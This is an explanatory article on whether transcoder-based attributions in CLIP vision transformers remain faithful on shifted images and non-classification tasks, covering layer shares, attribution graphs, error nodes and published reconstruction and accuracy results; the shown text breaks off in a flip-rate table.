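# Testing whether transcoder attributions in vision models stay faithful on unfamiliar images and on tasks beyond classification

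## Transcoders, attributions and faithfulness: the background

A transcoder is a sparse, interpretable replacement for part of a neural network. Researchers use transcoders to attribute a network's answer to the layers that produced it. In vision models, they have mostly tested these attributions on image classification and on images similar to the transcoder's training data.

The settings where people would like to use transcoder attributions look rather different from the test settings. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) mentions medical imaging and accessibility tools, and advises practitioners to treat attribution maps as approximations of the model's behavior. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues worked with a pure vision model, trained and tested on the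 same three image collections, and left other vision tasks for future work.

### One image through a vision transformer

ViT-B/32 is one of the two networks that Chatzoudis and colleagues studied. It is the image half of a CLIP model, a pair of networks that learned to place a picture close to its caption. Given an image 224 pixels square, it cuts the image into squares 32 pixels wide, seven rows of seven, which makes 49 patches. Each patch becomes a vector of 768 numbers, called a patch token. The network adds one more vector, the [CLS] token, which belongs to no patch and ends up summarising the whole image. These 50 vectors then pass through 12 layers. (The other network, ViT-B/16, uses patches half as wide and so has 196 patch tokens.)

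Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between tokens by giving each token a weighted mix of information from the others, with weights that depend on the image. The second, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, then transforms each token separately. When it processes the token for a patch showing a dog's ear, for example, it can use information from neighbouring patches only if attention has already added that information to the token.

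Both parts add their result to the token's vector and overwrite nothing. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write this out for language models, and vision transformers share the layout. Leaving aside a rescaling step, a layer computes

x′ = x + attention(x), and then x″ = x′ + MLP(x′).

So the final vector is the sum of the starting vector, 12 attention outputs and 12 MLP outputs. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Since each layer adds to it, one can ask what each layer contributed, but the answer is not simple because early layers also affect what later layers add.

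### From the sparse autoencoder to the cross-layer transcoder

A single neuron in an MLP block often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to explain the block neuron by neuron. One explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions and so has to overlap them. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition as a hypothesis. Whether or not it is correct, researchers have responded by looking for meaningful directions in activation space instead of interpreting individual neurons.

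A sparse autoencoder does this for the activation vector h at one place in the network. It computes a long list z of feature activations, nearly all zero, and reconstructs the vector as h ≈ Dz. The columns of D are learned directions, together called the dictionary. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features. Instead of the penalty, some versions cap the number of features that can be active at once.

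That describes what a vector contains but not how the network computed it, which Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) name as a weakness of the method in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*. Suppose, to use an example from Dunefsky and colleagues, that on one text a feature for Polish surnames before an MLP block drives some other feature after it. An experiment on that text can't show whether English surnames would also drive the later feature, or whether there are texts where the Polish-surname feature is active and the later one is not. Tracing the effect through the neurons is impractical because there are too many to account for.

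A transcoder keeps the architecture and changes the target. It reads the MLP block's *input* and predicts the block's *output*, so training minimises

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where TC(x) is the transcoder's prediction, ‖z‖₁ is the summed size of the feature activations and λ sets how heavily to penalise them. The features now span the computation itself, and the link between two of them no longer runs through a tangle of neurons. The change seems to cost nothing in readability. When Dunefsky and colleagues rated features from a language model without knowing which method had produced them, they found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 autoencoder features. Paulo and colleagues, also on language models but with automated scoring, found a larger gap in the transcoders' favour.

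These are per-layer transcoders: one for each MLP block, each writing to its own layer only. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, loosened that restriction. In their cross-layer transcoder a feature still reads at one layer, but it helps to predict the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The design belongs to a family of cross-layer dictionaries, the crosscoders, that Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, had introduced the year before. The prediction for layer j is then a sum over source layers,

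ŷⱼ = z₁W₁ⱼ + z₂W₂ⱼ + … + zⱼWⱼⱼ,

where zᵢ holds the feature activations at layer i and Wᵢⱼ is the dictionary that carries them to layer j.

The purpose of cross-layer transcoders was to reduce repetition. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that per-layer transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version collapsed them all into features at layer 1. The average path from input to output was 2.3 links long with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer ones. Shorter paths are easier to read and less easily broken, since a single missing feature cuts off everything before it in the path.

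Cross-layer transcoders have two drawbacks. The first is size, since a 12-layer network needs 78 dictionaries where per-layer transcoders need 12. A cross-layer transcoder for ViT-B/32 would have about 850 million weights, based on Barez and colleagues' formula and the dictionary size that Chatzoudis and colleagues chose (16 features for every dimension). That is roughly ten times as many as the vision transformer it is meant to explain. The second drawback is harder to quantify. If the original network amplifies "Copenhagen" step by step, a cross-layer transcoder hides that. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that its causal structure differs from the network's, and that this raises the risk of the two working in different ways.

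### Attribution

A replacement model is the original model with some or all MLP blocks swapped for their transcoder predictions and attention left in place. An attribution is a number measuring how much credit one source gets for an output or for an activation inside the network. Attributions take two forms here. A layer share is the fraction of a reconstructed MLP output credited to the features of one source layer. Chatzoudis and colleagues use layer shares to describe how CLIP assembles its final representation. An attribution graph is more detailed. It is computed for one input at a time and has weighted links from the input through individual features to the output.

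Both describe the transcoder, and they describe the network only as far as the transcoder is a good substitute for it. Attribution graphs mark part of the gap with error nodes, which stand for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. With the errors added back and the attention patterns held fixed, the graph's version of the model is guaranteed to match the original exactly on that input, so the match isn't evidence that the transcoder is faithful. How much of the graph the errors take up is more informative. Ameisen and colleagues gave a language model a request for malware in scrambled spelling, far from ordinary text, and almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node. They could not trace where the refusal came from. A layer share would not reveal this kind of failure, because it is a fraction of the reconstruction, however poor that reconstruction is.

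### Faithful to what?

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties of explanations that people often confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "cow" because of the grass. A heat map over the cow would be plausible but unfaithful. The faithful heat map would cover the grass, even though it would look wrong to people. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgements of an explanation's quality. They also rule out using correct labels supplied by people, because wrong predictions need explaining as much as right ones. For vision-language models, *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) likewise adopts a definition in which a faithful explanation describes the model's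 own decision process, which may have little to do with a good argument for the answer.

The standard of comparison is therefore the model's own computation, errors included. If CLIP classifies a wolf as a husky, a faithful transcoder must also lead to "husky". Chatzoudis and colleagues note that swapping in transcoders sometimes improves CLIP's accuracy, in one setting from 61.65 to 62.08 per cent, and they count this in the method's favour. But the improvement is slight evidence against faithfulness, because it means the replacement model correctly classifies some images that CLIP gets wrong.

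A better first check is output agreement, how closely the replacement model's outputs match those of the original model. Three measures recur:

- The flip rate is the share of inputs on which the two models' top answers differ.
- KL divergence compares the full set of probabilities. If the original gives answer a the probability p(a) and the replacement gives it q(a), it is the sum over all answers of p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)), which is zero when the two agree everywhere.
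- R-squared applies to activations inside the network and so measures reconstruction, a step before the output. It is one minus the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the true activations. A perfect transcoder scores 1, one that always predicts the average scores 0, and a worse one goes negative.

*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) shows why the flip rate should be measured alongside accuracy. When transcoders replaced all 12 MLP blocks of a CLIP vision transformer, accuracy on images of icons fell only from 74.3 to 72.9 per cent, but the top answer changed on 9.8 per cent of images (the flip rate). Accuracy changed much less because flips from wrong to right partly offset flips from right to wrong, and flips between two wrong answers don't affect it.

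A faithful transcoder must match the original model's outputs and also reach them by the same intermediate steps. The second property is called mechanistic faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that tests based on matching outputs assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This assumption is doubtful for transcoders. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) draws a comparison with sorting algorithms, many of which produce the same result from the same list through quite different steps. He argues that a sparse autoencoder runs less of this risk because it only describes what a vector contains. A transcoder replaces a computation, and the replacement can agree with the original on every training example but differ on other inputs. Ameisen and colleagues warn that even a cross-layer transcoder with zero error on its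 training distribution might have learned a fundamentally different function and have large errors on unfamiliar inputs.

Olah gives a reason to be somewhat less worried about unfaithfulness. A transcoder has to match the original model after every layer, which limits how much its computation can differ. (Two sorting programs whose memory had to match after each operation would probably be the same program.) However, *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a short study posted on LessWrong, built a toy model with known logic and found that cross-layer transcoders could rewrite a several-step computation as a sum of one-step ones, matching the model's behaviour but losing the intermediate steps. The usual penalty on active features can encourage this, because the one-step version may need fewer features. The evidence from real language models is preliminary,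 and none of this work concerns vision.

No test measures a model's reasoning directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness tests as proxies, each with its own assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail in some cases, so a yes-or-no verdict is not much use. They prefer to grade faithfulness by degree, separately for different tasks and regions of the input space. For transcoders in vision models, that means grading attributions separately for different kinds of images and different readouts.

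### Kinds of shift, kinds of readout

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a tool was built on and those it meets in use. Five kinds matter here, and they need not do the same damage:

- Corruption: the same scene with noise, blur, fog or heavy compression.
- Change of style: a sketch, painting or icon where the training set had photographs.
- New classes: objects that the transcoder's training images did not include.
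- New combinations of known things, such as a cow on a beach.
- A fine-tuned backbone. The images stay the same, but someone has trained the underlying network further, so its activations have moved.

"New" here means new to the transcoder. CLIP was trained on a vast and mixed collection of captioned images, including sketches, while a transcoder may have been trained on photographs of a hundred kinds of object. A pencil drawing can therefore be out-of-distribution for the transcoder even when it is in-distribution for CLIP.

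Transcoders can also face a distribution shift on familiar images. They train on the original network's activations, but in a replacement model each one receives inputs that earlier transcoders have slightly distorted. Ameisen and colleagues note that this takes transcoders off their training distribution. Their largest replacement model for an 18-layer language model predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which excluded easy cases. Any loss on unfamiliar images adds to the compounding error from earlier transcoders, so a careful test has to separate the two. Barez and colleagues judge that nobody has yet adequately evaluated cross-layer transcoders under distribution shift in language models, where most of the work has been done.

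The readout is the part of the final representation that a task uses. In zero-shot classification, CLIP computes a vector from the [CLS] token, compares it with text vectors for a list of class names, and picks the class with the closest vector. It needs no training on those classes. Segmentation and depth estimation need an output for every pixel, so they use all the patch tokens. Retrieval uses the similarity between two embeddings, which are summary vectors of two images or of an image and a text. In retrieval, a small error can reorder the results without changing any label.

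The choice of readout can determine whether an error is detected. After the last MLP block there is no more attention, so no information moves from the patch tokens to the [CLS] token. A transcoder could therefore scramble all 49 patch tokens at that point without changing any zero-shot label, so good classification results put no limit on this error. A segmentation model reading those tokens would return nonsense.

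Transcoders have also been tested outside classification, on image generation. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaces 32 MLP blocks in the image generator FLUX.1 [schnell] with transcoders, all at once, and compares the resulting images with the original model's on 512 prompts.

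## What the attribution numbers measure

Anyone testing faithfulness has to specify whether they are testing the layer share or the attribution graph. A layer share divides a vector into parts, while an attribution graph traces a single number, such as CLIP's score for "dog" on a particular photograph, back to its sources.

### The layer share

Take one token in one image, and write cᵢ for source layer i's term (zᵢWᵢⱼ in the earlier notation) in the cross-layer transcoder's prediction for the MLP block at layer j:

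ŷ = c₁ + c₂ + … + cⱼ.

Chatzoudis and colleagues turn each term into a score by projecting it onto the total:

shareᵢ = ⟨cᵢ, ŷ⟩ / ‖ŷ‖².

Here ⟨a, b⟩ is the inner product (multiply matching entries and add them up), and ‖ŷ‖² is the inner product of ŷ with itself. A term gets a large share if it points the same way as the total, zero if it is at right angles to it, and a negative share if it points against it. When a share is negative, the other shares add up to more than one. Chatzoudis and colleagues read negative shares as redundancy between layers, though one layer correcting another's overshoot would also produce them. They average the shares over images and tokens, but keep the [CLS] token separate from the patch tokens, which outnumber it 49 to one in ViT-B/32 and would otherwise dominate the average.

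For any single token the shares sum to one. Adding up the numerators gives ⟨c₁ + … + cⱼ, ŷ⟩, which is ⟨ŷ, ŷ⟩, which is the denominator. (This needs a reconstruction without a constant term. The language-model transcoders that Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) describe in *CLT-Forge* add a learned constant vector at each layer, and it would need a share of its own.)

The true MLP output, y, matters during training, but afterwards the shares depend only on the terms cᵢ. They sum to one whether the reconstruction is good or bad. They also don't depend on the reconstruction's size. If every term shrank to a tenth of its value on an unfamiliar image, the shares would stay the same.

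Even when the reconstruction is perfect, a share of 0.4 for layer 3 means only that features read off at layer 3 supply 40 per cent of the transcoder's *prediction* of the MLP output at layer 12. It doesn't mean that the MLP block at layer 3 produced 40 per cent of that output, whose only immediate source in the original network is the MLP block at layer 12. The shares at the last layer describe the output of the last MLP block, which is one of the 25 vectors that add up to CLIP's final representation, although Chatzoudis and colleagues describe them as showing how CLIP forms that representation. A direction that takes up much of the last block's output may also matter little to the readout, since a share measures length and CLIP's label depends on how the [CLS] token compares with the text vectors.

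### The same shares from a failed reconstruction

A small example shows how little the shares depend on accuracy. Suppose there are two source layers and the vectors have two entries.

On a familiar image the true output is (1, 0). Layer 1 contributes (0.7, 0) and layer 2 contributes (0.3, 0), so the reconstruction is exact and the shares are 0.70 and 0.30.

On a shifted image the true output is (0, 1). Layer 1 now contributes (0.35, 0) and layer 2 contributes (0.15, 0.1), so the reconstruction is (0.5, 0.1). Its squared length is 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26. Its inner products with the two contributions are 0.175 and 0.085, and dividing these by 0.26 gives shares of 0.67 and 0.33.

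The transcoder has missed almost everything on the shifted image. Its squared error is 0.25 + 0.81 = 1.06, slightly worse than the error of 1 it would have made by predicting zero. Yet anyone comparing only the two sets of shares would conclude that the network builds its output in nearly the same way on both images.

Projecting onto the true output y and scoring the error as well fixes this. The error e = y − ŷ is the part of the output that the transcoder failed to reproduce. Then y = c₁ + … + cⱼ + e, and the scores ⟨cᵢ, y⟩ / ‖y‖² and ⟨e, y⟩ / ‖y‖² sum to one for the same reason as before. On the shifted image, the scores are 0 for layer 1, 0.1 for layer 2 and 0.9 for the error.

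| Source | Familiar image: share of reconstruction | Familiar image: share of true output | Shifted image: share of reconstruction | Shifted image: share of true output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Layer 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Error | none | 0 | none | 0.90 |

This takes almost no extra compute, since a single run of the original network gives y. But the error share can hide large errors. If the true output is (1, 0) and the reconstruction is (1, 1), the error is (0, −1). This error is as long as the true output but at right angles to it, so its share is zero. Averaging over images can also hide errors, because reconstructions that overshoot have negative error shares, which can cancel the positive shares from those that undershoot. The relative squared error, ‖e‖² / ‖y‖², should therefore be reported with the shares. It is 1.06 on the shifted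 image above and 1 in the right-angle case.

If an MLP block adds roughly the same large vector on every image, a transcoder can have a misleadingly small error share just by reproducing that vector. Subtracting from each term its average over a reference set of images removes the common part and leaves what varies from image to image.

Even a faithful transcoder's shares may change under shift, because CLIP may use different layers on a sketch than on a photograph. So neither stable nor changing shares are evidence about faithfulness until the error is known.

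### How an attribution graph is built

Ameisen and colleagues developed the graph method for language models. A graph has four kinds of node: the embedded inputs (words, or image patches in a vision model), the active features, the error nodes and the outputs. A transformer is too nonlinear for credit to divide neatly among these nodes, so the method first builds a simplified version of the network for one input, called the local replacement model. The steps are as follows.

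1. Run the original network once on the input. Store its attention patterns, the numbers it divides by when it rescales vectors, its MLP outputs and the transcoder's feature activations.
2. Freeze attention. The complicated part of an attention block is how it chooses its weights. With the weights fixed at their stored values, what remains is linear.
3. Freeze normalisation. Before each block the network divides the token's vector by a measure of its spread. With that divisor fixed, this step is linear too. *DifFRACT* spells out a detail for image generators: the normalisation step also subtracts the vector's mean, which is already linear and so needs no freezing.
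4. Replace every MLP block with its transcoder prediction plus the stored error, y − ŷ.
5. Choose a target, which is an output or a feature, and compute how much each earlier node adds to it.

The amount that a source feature s adds to a target feature t is the weight of the edge between them:

A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t).

The activation aₛ is how strongly the source feature s fires on this input. The factor w(s→t) is how much the target's preactivation (its value before the rule that decides whether it fires) rises per unit of aₛ, with everything in steps 2 and 3 frozen. In the simplest case, both features belong to per-layer transcoders and sit on the same token, and the effect travels only along the residual stream. Then w is the inner product of the learned direction that s writes and the learned direction that t reads, apart from the frozen rescaling. Through attention, s can also affect t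 from another token, scaled by the frozen attention weight, and w sums over all routes. For a cross-layer transcoder, w also sums over every layer that s writes to before the layer where t reads.

Suppose s has activation 2 and writes the direction (0.5, 0), while t reads the direction (0.6, 0.8). The inner product is 0.3, so the edge weight is 0.6. If the image patches add another 0.1 directly and an error node adds 0.3, the target's preactivation is 1.0, and 30 per cent of it is unexplained.

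These edges take fairly little computation. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), whose open-source library *circuit-tracer* implements the method for language models, note that one backward pass from a target gives all its incoming edges at once, and that the values are exact within the frozen model. Earlier methods either removed features one at a time, which took a separate run for each, or used approximations. Full graphs take much more computation because they have many targets. *DifFRACT* allows up to 1,000 backward passes per graph, which takes about 40 minutes on one high-end processor.

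*DifFRACT* shows that a target's incoming edges sum exactly to its preactivation minus a constant, which contains the learned offsets and other terms that belong to no source. *DifFRACT* explains the preactivation instead of the activation because only the preactivation is additive, and because it still has a value when the feature is inactive.

### Exact on its own input

The match with the original network on this input is exact by construction, because step 4 restores every MLP output, and attention and normalisation use stored values.

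This argument holds regardless of the transcoder's quality. A transcoder that always predicted zero would give an equally exact local replacement model, because each error node would contain the whole MLP output. But error nodes have outgoing edges and no incoming ones, so a path traced backwards stops when it reaches one. On an unfamiliar image, the attributions will still add up, but a failing transcoder will produce paths that stop at error nodes before they reach the image.

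That only works if the graph includes the errors. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* applies the edge formula to CLIP and DINOv2 (a vision transformer trained without captions) and ranks features by a quantity called MassFlow. The output starts with a mass of one, and each node passes its mass back to the nodes that feed it, in proportion to their positive edge weights. The graph has transcoder features between one embedding and one output, but no error nodes. The features therefore get all the credit, however poor the reconstruction, and layer shares have the same weakness. The paper's transcoders reconstruct icons fairly well, so the omission may matter little there. On images where reconstruction is worse, MassFlow would need error nodes before it could be trusted.

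Vision graphs also lose information when researchers merge positions. A feature can fire on many patches at once, and giving each patch its own node makes the graph very large, typically about 10,000 nodes in *DifFRACT* for a target in the image stream. *DifFRACT* sums a feature's edges over all positions, which preserves the total but can hide cancellation, such as when a feature supports the target from one patch and opposes it from another. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* averages activations over patches, which may be acceptable for a whole-image label but is harder to accept for a readout that uses each patch separately.

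### Completeness and replacement scores

How much of a graph the errors take up can be condensed into two scores, and both start from a measure of influence. Take the absolute value of every edge and rescale so that each node's incoming edges sum to one. The strength of a path is the product of the edges along it, and a node's influence is the summed strength of all paths from it to the output. In matrix form, if A holds the rescaled edges, then

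B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

holds the influence of every node on every other. The powers of A correspond to paths of one link, two links and so on.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), a language-model paper that uses both scores, gives compact definitions:

- The completeness score is the fraction of each node's incoming edges that come from features or inputs and not from error nodes, averaged over nodes in proportion to their influence on the output.
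- The replacement score is the fraction of end-to-end paths, by strength, that run from the input to the output entirely through features.

Suppose the output gets 0.8 of its incoming weight from a feature F and 0.2 from an error node, while F gets 0.5 from the image and 0.5 from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. The completeness score is a weighted average of the non-error shares, 0.8 for the output with weight 1 and 0.5 for F with weight 0.8, which gives (0.8 + 0.4) / 1.8 = 0.67. Completeness gives partial credit for each step, while the replacement score drops at every step that loses weight to error.

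For one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder, against 0.78 and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders. The completeness scores are nearly equal, and the large gap in replacement is probably mostly due to path length. If each link keeps 0.80 of its weight, a path of 2.3 links (the cross-layer average on their Copenhagen prompt) keeps 0.60. At 0.78 per link, a path of 3.7 links (the per-layer average) keeps 0.40. This rough calculation mixes two prompts, but its results are close to both replacement scores.

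If that is right, a higher replacement score doesn't show that cross-layer transcoders are more faithful, because a transcoder would score better by skipping steps that the original network takes. The score is more useful for comparing how one transcoder does on familiar and unfamiliar inputs, since the architecture stays the same.

The scores also measure something different from reconstruction accuracy. On the open language models GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95, with transcoders that explain only 70 to 80 per cent of the variance in MLP outputs. The scores may be high because much of the reconstruction error lies in directions that barely affect later features. A segmentation model or a retrieval system might depend on those directions, so a high score for one output doesn't guarantee a high score for another.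 Draye and colleagues also tried training transcoders directly for the replacement score, but the results were unstable and noisy.

Pruning also changes the scores. Researchers remove minor nodes because full graphs are unreadable, and Ameisen and colleagues count whatever they remove as error. On a prompt about an acronym, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 (their default setting) and 0.58 with 27. Comparisons between familiar and shifted images should therefore use unpruned graphs, or at least the same pruning rule for both.

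### Where the linear picture stops

The edges are exact for one input and one set of active features. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate away from that point.

This matters most for the choice of active features. The transcoders in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* keep the 1,024 largest of 49,152 features at each layer and set the rest to zero. The paper derives its edge formula by assuming that the target feature is among the 1,024 selected for that image. Under that assumption, the target's activation is a linear function of earlier activations, but the selection itself is not linear. A little noise that raises one feature's value can push another out of the top 1,024, which sets the second to zero even though no edge connects the two.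 Transcoders that use a threshold avoid this competition, but their features still switch on and off. The clean and blurred versions of a photograph therefore each need their own graph, with its own error nodes.

Inactive features don't appear in an attribution graph unless a researcher adds them by hand. In a language model, Ameisen and colleagues found "can't answer" features that stay off because features for known people and facts suppress them, so their inactivity was part of the explanation for the model's behavior. Distribution shift could cause a related problem. If a transcoder's dog feature fails to fire on a pencil drawing of a dog, the graph has no node for it, and its missing contribution to the MLP output becomes unlabelled error.

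Another gap is that, because attention is frozen, a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why attention moved it. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph traces the answer "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally", which is correct but explains little, because the interesting step was finding the right earlier word. In CLIP, the [CLS] token gets all its information about the image through attention. A graph can show that information from a patch of grass supported the label "cow", but not why the [CLS] token attended to the grass.

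### Testing graphs by changing the model

Ameisen and colleagues intervened on features to test whether the simplified model works in the same way as the original. These results all come from language models.

The starting point was the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model. Its reconstruction was quite good, with an average relative error of 11.5 per cent using 88 active features per token. But the full replacement model that used this transcoder matched the original model's next token only half the time.

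Next they checked whether influence in the graph predicts what happens when a feature is removed. On 20 prompts, they ablated each feature in turn and measured how far the model's output probabilities moved. Influence over all paths predicted this best, followed by the direct edge to the output and then the feature's activation. For pairs of features, they compared the graph's influence of one on the other with the change in the second after ablating the first, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. This is decent evidence that graphs put effects in roughly the right order, but a rank correlation doesn't show whether the sizes of the effects are right.

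The most demanding test compared the whole local replacement model with the original. Ameisen and colleagues froze attention in both models, made the same small change to one token in each, and subtracted each model's undisturbed run to see how the change spread. They tried changes in random directions, changes in directions that features read, and changes to an earlier feature, which they consider the most natural of the three.

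One layer later, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. At that cosine, the error can't be lower than 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 however well the vectors' lengths match, so most of the disagreement at this stage was in direction. Over further layers the directions drifted apart gradually, while the errors in size could become large, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the normalisation step is responsible, because the original network rescales a disturbed vector and a model with frozen divisors can't.

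Cross-layer transcoders had no clear advantage here. Per-layer transcoders gave similar cosines and a lower error after one layer, although their errors then grew slightly faster in the largest models. This is another reason not to treat the higher replacement score as a sign of faithfulness.

Targeted interventions gave more encouraging results. Claude 3.5 Haiku normally answers 95 when asked for 36 + 59. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98, as if it had kept the rough size of the sum and added 9 to 9 for the last digit. But reversing the features for the 9 gave 91, and by the same reasoning it should have given 92. The researchers warn against reading too much into the digits.

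These case studies are a fairly lenient test. Ameisen and colleagues typically changed groups of features together, tried several ranges of layers and kept the range with the largest effect. To change an answer, they often had to push features to negative multiples of their original values, because setting them to zero did too little. They also explain that direct edges are almost certain to pass. With attention frozen, the effect of feature A on feature B follows from fixed weights, so suppressing A lowers B more or less automatically. The experiments are informative when they test effects further along, such as whether B changes feature C and C changes the answer, as the graph predicts.

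## What has been shown on familiar images

Chatzoudis and colleagues have probably run the most thorough tests of transcoder attributions in a vision transformer. They trained cross-layer transcoders on the two CLIP networks described earlier, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, using three collections of images. CIFAR-100 has tiny photographs, 32 pixels square, of 100 kinds of object. These have to be enlarged for CLIP, and one ViT-B/32 patch then covers fewer than five of the original pixels in each direction. COCO has everyday scenes that often contain several objects. ImageNet-100 has sharper photographs from 100 classes of ImageNet, which researchers often use to train classifiers. They trained each transcoder on one collection and tested it on the same one.

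They also compared three rules for deciding which features are active. ReLU-Top-k keeps the 128 largest positive features for each token, Abs-Top-k keeps the 128 largest in magnitude, whether positive or negative, and JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold. Combining the three rules with two networks and three collections gave 18 transcoders. The numbers below are for ReLU-Top-k unless stated otherwise.

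Every transcoder was trained on activations from the unmodified network, but Chatzoudis and colleagues let errors build up during testing, so their accuracy results include the compounding error described earlier.

The paper ambiguously describes its accuracy tests as using "the same test splits used for training CLTs" (cross-layer transcoders). This probably means the test portions of the same three collections. If the transcoders had been trained on the test images, the results would show even less about new images.

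### How well the transcoders reconstruct each block

The transcoders captured most of the variation in the MLP outputs, with R-squared between 0.85 and 0.95 when averaged over layers. ViT-B/16 was usually easier to reconstruct than ViT-B/32. Chatzoudis and colleagues suggest this is because each token carries less information when patches are smaller, but they didn't test that explanation.

R-squared differed widely between layers. For ViT-B/32 on CIFAR-100, it was at least 0.96 in the first and last blocks but about 0.86 in the eighth to tenth. The other two rules did worse in the later middle layers, at 0.80 to 0.84.

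A low R-squared doesn't always mean that replacing the block does harm. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Prisma*, an open-source toolkit for vision models, released per-layer transcoders for CLIP trained on the full ImageNet collection. For each of the first 11 blocks, they reported how much variance the transcoder explained and how well the network still classified images, on a scale where 0 means deleting the block's output and 100 means leaving it unchanged. The third block's transcoder explained 93 per cent of the variance and scored 84, while the fifth block's explained 76 per cent and scored 97. R-squared doesn't measure whether later layers use the direction of an error.

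The results from Chatzoudis and colleagues support the same conclusion. On CIFAR-100 with ViT-B/16, the JumpReLU and ReLU-Top-k transcoders both had an average R-squared of 0.937. But when the researchers replaced every block with a transcoder for every token, accuracy was 62.45 per cent with JumpReLU and 58.82 per cent with ReLU-Top-k.

### Replacing [CLS], the patch tokens or both

Chatzoudis and colleagues then measured zero-shot accuracy with transcoders replacing the MLP blocks for the [CLS] token alone, for the patch tokens alone and for all tokens. The table gives accuracy in per cent with all 12 blocks replaced.

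| Images and network | Original | [CLS] only | Patch tokens only | All tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ViT-B/32 | 61.65 | 61.74 | 51.12 | 51.12 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-B/16 | 65.97 | 65.92 | 58.57 | 58.82 |
| COCO, ViT-B/32 | 43.12 | 43.36 | 38.94 | 39.12 |
| COCO, ViT-B/16 | 43.56 | 43.62 | 42.00 | 42.08 |
| ImageNet-100, ViT-B/32 | 80.42 | 80.86 | 68.74 | 68.90 |
| ImageNet-100, ViT-B/16 | 84.34 | 84.02 | 81.40 | 80.94 |

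Replacing [CLS] alone barely lowers accuracy, but replacing the patch tokens lowers it by up to 12 points. Although the classifier uses only [CLS], attention carries errors to it from the patch tokens. The worst result came from Abs-Top-k on ImageNet-100, where accuracy fell from 80.42 to 60.26 per cent.

The [CLS] result is less impressive than it looks because the original network still does most of the computation. Transcoders replace only the [CLS] outputs, so the other 49 tokens in ViT-B/32 still go through the original MLP blocks, and attention brings nearly correct information from them to [CLS] at every layer.

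Chatzoudis and colleagues suggest instead that [CLS] tolerates replacement because its reconstruction draws on many source layers, so an error in any one of them matters less. Their comparison with per-layer transcoders counts against this. A per-layer transcoder draws on only one source layer, yet replacing [CLS] in all 12 blocks with per-layer transcoders gave 61.40 per cent on CIFAR-100, close to the original 61.65. On COCO and ImageNet-100, the per-layer results were within 0.1 points of the original.

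For patch tokens, accuracy falls as more blocks are replaced, starting from the last. On CIFAR-100 with ViT-B/32, it was 61.69 per cent with the last five blocks replaced, 54.20 per cent with the last nine and 51.12 per cent with all 12. The last five include the eighth to tenth blocks, where reconstruction is worst, so even these seem safe to replace.

Every range of blocks that Chatzoudis and colleagues tested ended at the last block, so an error in the second block passed through ten more transcoders, compared with one for an error in the eleventh. The early blocks may be especially sensitive, or their errors may have a larger effect because they pass through more transcoders. Replacing only the early blocks would separate these two explanations.

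With all tokens and all 12 blocks replaced, per-layer transcoders classified slightly better than cross-layer ones: 53.89 against 51.12 per cent on CIFAR-100, 39.54 against 39.12 on COCO, and 70.10 against 68.90 on ImageNet-100. Chatzoudis and colleagues consider the two very similar, and prefer the cross-layer version because only it gives layer shares. The cross-layer version credits part of each MLP output to earlier layers, while the per-layer version credits none to them. If both classify about equally well, accuracy can't show which division of credit is closer to how CLIP works.

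### Answers that change while accuracy stays level

In their supplement, Chatzoudis and colleagues report flip rates and KL divergence for ViT-B/32 on CIFAR-100. The accuracy changes differ slightly from those in their main results, but the pattern is the same.

| Tokens | Blocks replaced | Accuracy change (points) | Flip rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | All 12 | +0.07 | 10.4% | 0.034 |
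| [CLS] | Last five | +0.01 | 9.5% | 0.030 |
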